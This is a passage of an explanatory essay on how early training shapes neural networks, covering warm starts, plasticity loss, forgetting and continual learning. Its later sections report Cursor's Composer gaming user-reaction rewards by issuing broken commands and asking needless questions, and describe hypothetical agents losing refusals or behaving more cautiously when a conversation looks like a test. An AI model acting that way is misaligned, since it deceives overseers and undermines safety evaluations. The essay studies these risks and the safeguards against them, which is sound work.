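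Only new labels can expose this. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives a way to measure concept change, but it needs labelled examples from both the old and the new source. The bank could start by having investigators label a random sample of 100 cases from a group to which its label-shift correction gives a 56% probability of fraud. If they find only 30 frauds, the result is more than five standard errors below the prediction, so the correction must be wrong.

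A few labels can also be enough for a small correction to a model. After such a change, old data may reveal little about the new source, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which uses about 10 to 100 new labelled examples to adapt a model to small changes. Even 100 examples are far too few to train a fraud model from scratch, since they leave a statistical error of about 0.32 with v = 10 and constants of 1, as before. But they are enough to estimate a single number, such as the fraud rate among flagged cases, with a standard error of at most 0.05. So the bank should use its first new labels to correct a few important probabilities, and retrain the whole model once it has thousands of labels.

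## What initial training still controls in neural networks

Once the bank has enough new labels to retrain its whole model, it has to choose whether to start training from the old model's weights or from random ones. This choice can change how a neural network behaves even when the training examples are exactly the same, whereas an average of all the data would be the same from either starting point.

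### Why the order of the data matters

Gradient descent fits a model's weights to the current examples, so the order in which examples arrive can matter. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and two training examples:

- A has the input (1, 0) and the label 2.
- B has the input (1, 1) and the label 1.

The learner trains on one example until it fits perfectly, then moves on to the other.

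| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B, then A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and B together | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Training on B changes both weights by the same amount, so it can't change the difference between them. If A came first, that difference stays at 2 even after a million more copies of B. A is then only about one in a million of the training examples, but both weights would be different without it. The first row also shows forgetting, because the prediction for A has fallen from 2 to 1.5.

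This model would reach the same weights from any starting point if it had enough varied examples to determine every weight and trained repeatedly on all of them. A large network usually has many sets of weights that fit its training data equally well, and its starting point influences which set training reaches. Parts of the network can also stop learning. A common type of unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If early training makes z negative for every input, the unit's gradient is zero, and later examples can't change its weights unless earlier layers change its inputs.

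The order of training can also reduce the influence of the initial data. If the bank estimates its fraud rate by using each transaction once and moving the estimate 0.1% of the way towards that transaction's label, the initial data lose weight just as they do under exponential decay with g = 0.999.

### Warm starts

A warm start means training a model from an existing model's weights. Ash and Adams (2019) tested this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* by splitting image datasets into random halves. They trained a model on one half until it stopped improving, then on both halves, and compared it with a model trained on both halves from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for models trained with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent.

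| Model and images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer ResNet, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, house numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet fitted its training images as well as one trained from scratch but did worse on new images. Drift can't explain this gap, because both halves of the data came from the same source. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. A few passes through the first half were enough to cause the gap, and when images arrived 1,000 at a time, it widened as the data grew.

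With some settings, warm-started networks matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so training had apparently erased both the benefit and the harm of the warm start.

Ash and Adams noticed that new examples produced much larger gradients than old ones, which the network already fitted. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. In a network with L layers of max(0, z) units and no constant terms, shrinking multiplies the outputs by λ to the power L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the outputs fall to 22% of their former size. The network still ranks the classes in the same order, but it is less confident, so the old examples produce sizeable gradients again. In the test with batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy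 of training from scratch and took much less time.

Warm starts often help when new data are scarce. Ash and Adams trained networks on one dataset and then on part of another. The earlier training was often useful when that part was small, but a fresh start frequently did better once it was large enough. It therefore makes sense for the bank to keep its old weights when it has a few hundred labels from a new source, and to test a fresh start against them once it has many thousands.

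None of these experiments used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or changed the learning rate during training, so they may exaggerate the problem for networks trained in the usual way. Later results depend on the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on large weights generally made small warm-started models more accurate than fresh ones, but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger network. Shrink and perturb worked well there, as did resetting the last layer.

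Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute much of the problem to the size of the weights. In many modern networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant hardly changes the output, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. With Adam, this relative size, or effective learning rate, is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size during early training, each later update has half the effect.

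One method rescales the weights to their original size after each update and raises the learning rate when the CUSUM drift detector finds a change in the loss. With this method, networks trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on all of it for another 70, reached the same final accuracy. Leaving out either the rescaling or the detector made the results worse.

They also trained a small network on modular arithmetic, where such networks typically memorise the training examples within about 1,000 steps but fail on new ones. Raising the effective learning rate several hundred thousand steps later still led it to a solution that worked on new examples. An early solution can therefore persist because later updates are too small to change it, even though the network can learn a better one.

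### Early experience in reinforcement learning

A poor start can do more harm in reinforcement learning, because a poor policy also gathers poor data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The learner collected 100 transitions, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then continued normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions, even though the first 100 were then only about 0.01% of the total.

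That training setup is unrealistic, but a learner in a milder version, which made nine updates per step, also performed badly. It had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it. When the researchers gave its stored data to a new network with random weights, that network learned quickly and approached the best possible performance.

Uniform sampling from a growing replay buffer adds to the problem, because old transitions have had more chances to be drawn. If the learner draws one batch of size B at every step, it draws a transition collected at step i about B × ln(T/i) times by step T. After a million steps, it has used a transition from step 1,000 about 66 times as often as one from step 900,000, even though both have the same share of the buffer.

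To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network to random weights but keep the buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resets raised the typical score from 501 to 656 for the SAC method and from 569 to 762 for DrQ. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. In a running task where SAC already succeeded consistently, resets caused only brief drops in performance. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

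In the robot-arm experiment with WSRL, by contrast, the learner discarded its initial data and benefited from keeping its weights, which already produced a fairly good policy. The resets helped learners whose weights had overfitted to a small amount of early experience. Whether to keep the weights or the data therefore depends on how well the early training went.

Raising the learning rate is a gentler alternative to a reset, but its benefits are uneven. In Atari games, Lyle and colleagues found clear gains for learners that updated often, provided the rate rose and fell repeatedly early in training and then stayed low. For learners that updated less often, final performance was about the same with repeated cycles as with a single gradual reduction.

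### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning because it has trained for a long time. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave one network a sequence of 2,000 tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of images, such as cats and houses. The classes were paired at random, so the tasks didn't get harder on average.

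*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images for each task and was then tested on 200 others. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a linear model achieves. Each test covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the decline.

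Another network learned 100 classes of image, five at a time, and continued to train on the old classes as new ones arrived. It was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch up to 40 classes, but 5% less accurate by 100. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its environment had not changed.

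Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, prevented the decline in the 100-class test by resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. On the two-class tasks, a penalty on large weights let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks without any randomness, so the paper's conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a random element in training is too strong for those tasks. The penalty alone worked less well with the ant, because it kept the weights too small for the policy to favour good actions strongly enough.

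These experiments are weaker evidence about the influence of initial data than the experiments on warm starts and early overfitting. Nobody tested whether a different first task would have changed the outcome, and the length of training may matter more than which images came first.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens from each of eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

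At first, training on other languages usually helped with Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. The smallest models declined after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. A formula fitted to the results gives the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins:

blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of parameters)^0.83

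Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions are extrapolations from much smaller models, and two of the eight fit the formula poorly. The predictions agree with one outside result, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues attribute to Springer and co-workers (2025). Billion-parameter models trained on more than 2 trillion tokens responded worse to fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent harm after 2 trillion.

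Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes in the data. The cause is unclear. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units had become almost inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units.

### When new data erase old skills

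Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite problem, in which a network learns new data easily but loses what it learned before. In the two-weight example, training on B spoils the prediction for A because both examples use the first input. If B's input were (0, 1), training on it would not change w₁ and the model would forget nothing. Mixing old examples into the new data prevents much of this forgetting, as TiC-LM found with old web pages.

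The amount of forgetting also depends on how a model learns its new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce answers it is given, with reinforcement learning, where it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of training settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, and tested the models on unrelated skills.

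Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their performance on the old skills stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvement but caused substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers from those of the original. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in one wording 30% of the time, and correctly in another wording 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the two wordings in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new answers from the old is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the rarer wording also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or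 2.3.

They tested this explanation on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing and then learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many sets of labels were valid. Divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its weights explained at most 58%. When supervised training used the correct labels closest to the original model's answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help because it stays close to the original model, and supervised training can do the same with suitable labels.

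In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and nobody has tested the rule on the largest models. The mathematical argument shows that reinforcement learning finds the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the old one, but divergence measured in the other direction predicted forgetting best. This difference probably matters little in the small network, where the first measure explained 93% of the variation.

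The original model still influences the result of reinforcement learning because it determines which of many correct solutions the new model adopts. An answer that the original model never gives can't earn a reward, so training can't reinforce it.

### How far later training can override pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The later training seems easier to undo than pretraining. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. She also describes how training on a small amount of web text was enough to turn OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a purely pretrained model, and cites work from 2023 suggesting that fine-tuning adds a shallow "wrapper" around abilities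 the network already has.

If this is right, a model's earliest training is the hardest to remove. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues found that substantial fine-tuning did not erase the effect of the pretraining text's date. However, none of these results measures how much further training it would take to override what a model learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning was relatively brief, so a model that keeps learning for years could change much more.

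Chan considers forgetting a smaller problem than it used to be, because large models have more room for new knowledge and developers can replay old data. Even if that is true of general abilities, refusals may still be fragile. A developer who checks only whether a model can still do mathematics after an update could miss the loss of its safety training.

### A product that learns from its users

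Until recently, language models mostly stayed fixed between releases, but at least one product now updates frequently from its users' reactions. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on real interactions and can release a new version every five hours. Its reason is that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate than a computer. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's account to March 2026.

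According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts users' reactions into rewards. The company reports modest gains. Composer 1.5's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It sometimes issued broken commands to avoid a negative reward, or put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These habits are more of a nuisance than a danger, but they are direct evidence that training on live use can teach unintended behaviour.

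Unlike a model that changes during every conversation, each version of Cursor's model can stay fixed while people use it, so the company could in principle test every version before release. But the five hours between versions leave little time for testing. If a thorough evaluation takes a week, the version tested could be more than 30 versions old by the time the results arrive.

### Agents that train mostly after release

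More capable agents could learn continuously from long jobs, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that they could plausibly get most of their training after release. Before release, developers can remove harmful examples from the training data and include examples of good behaviour. By default, nobody selects the data from an agent's daily work in this way, and the agent learns whatever makes it succeed at the job. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their hours when they bill by the hour. It also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

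Whether such training would ever make up most of the total depends on how much data it uses. If each of Cursor's updates used 2 billion tokens and the original model had trained on 10 trillion, the new tokens would take almost three years to match the original number. But the fine-tuning examples suggest that a model's behaviour can change long before then, so the risk depends more on how strongly each update affects the model than on whether deployment data becomes the majority.

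The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users. If 99% of the users who object to its refusals have legitimate reasons, a model that learns from user satisfaction will score better by giving in every time, including to the other 1%. After enough updates, the original test of its refusals no longer describes the model people are using. The assistant might also pick up knowledge of security weaknesses from legitimate experts, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

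Continuous learning could also weaken a safeguard that depends on the initial data. Some developers remove dangerous information from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could learn this information anyway, perhaps from someone who supplies it in small pieces that a filter wouldn't catch.

All this is a forecast about future agents. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that large-scale continual learning had not yet reached the leading models and was probably still fairly far off. The essay on continual learning says companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents whose changes are unlimited and unreadable, but they might use such agents internally, or release them if competitors' agents became much more capable. Composer has already learned to exploit its rewards from users' reactions,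 but the erosion of refusals through ordinary use is still hypothetical here.

### Limiting and checking the changes

The most direct safeguard is to limit how far an agent may move from the version that passed its tests, and to repeat the tests if it reaches the limit. Divergence from the tested model is a natural measure because it predicted forgetting well in *RL's Razor*. The developer has to measure it from the tested version rather than the previous update, since more than 30 small changes a week can add up to a large one. *RL's Razor* tested general skills, though, so a small divergence may not guarantee that the agent will still refuse the requests it refused before.

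An agent that stores what it learns as text is easier to supervise, because a person or another program can read the notes and delete a harmful one. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a network's weights. However, an agent could pass on everything it has learned by copying the files, without needing access to its weights. Notes may also be inadequate for the hardest research, which could require changes to the weights.

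Developers could also keep training good behaviour after release, for example in a short session before each day's update. This resembles replay, with safety training as the old data. It could stop refusals from gradually eroding, but a short session may not be enough if the day's data strongly reinforces the opposite behaviour.

Repeated evaluation would keep test results current, but an agent with months of memories is hard to test realistically because testers would have to invent a believable history for it. Chan warns that an agent might also learn from the tests and improve its scores without becoming safer. Testing a copy and then discarding it, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, keeps the tests out of the agent's training. Developers could still undermine the tests by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best. Chan suggests less demanding checks that run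 during use, such as programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. She doubts these would be enough alone and notes that nobody has yet applied them to continually learning models.

Continual learning could also make models safer, because developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared in use. A fixed model repeats its mistakes until the next release, and changing its instructions may not get rid of them. Early correction would be especially valuable for an agent that gathers its own data, since a bad habit affects what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from. But a training method that teaches new skills well won't necessarily correct behaviour well, and developers have to notice a mistake before they can correct it.
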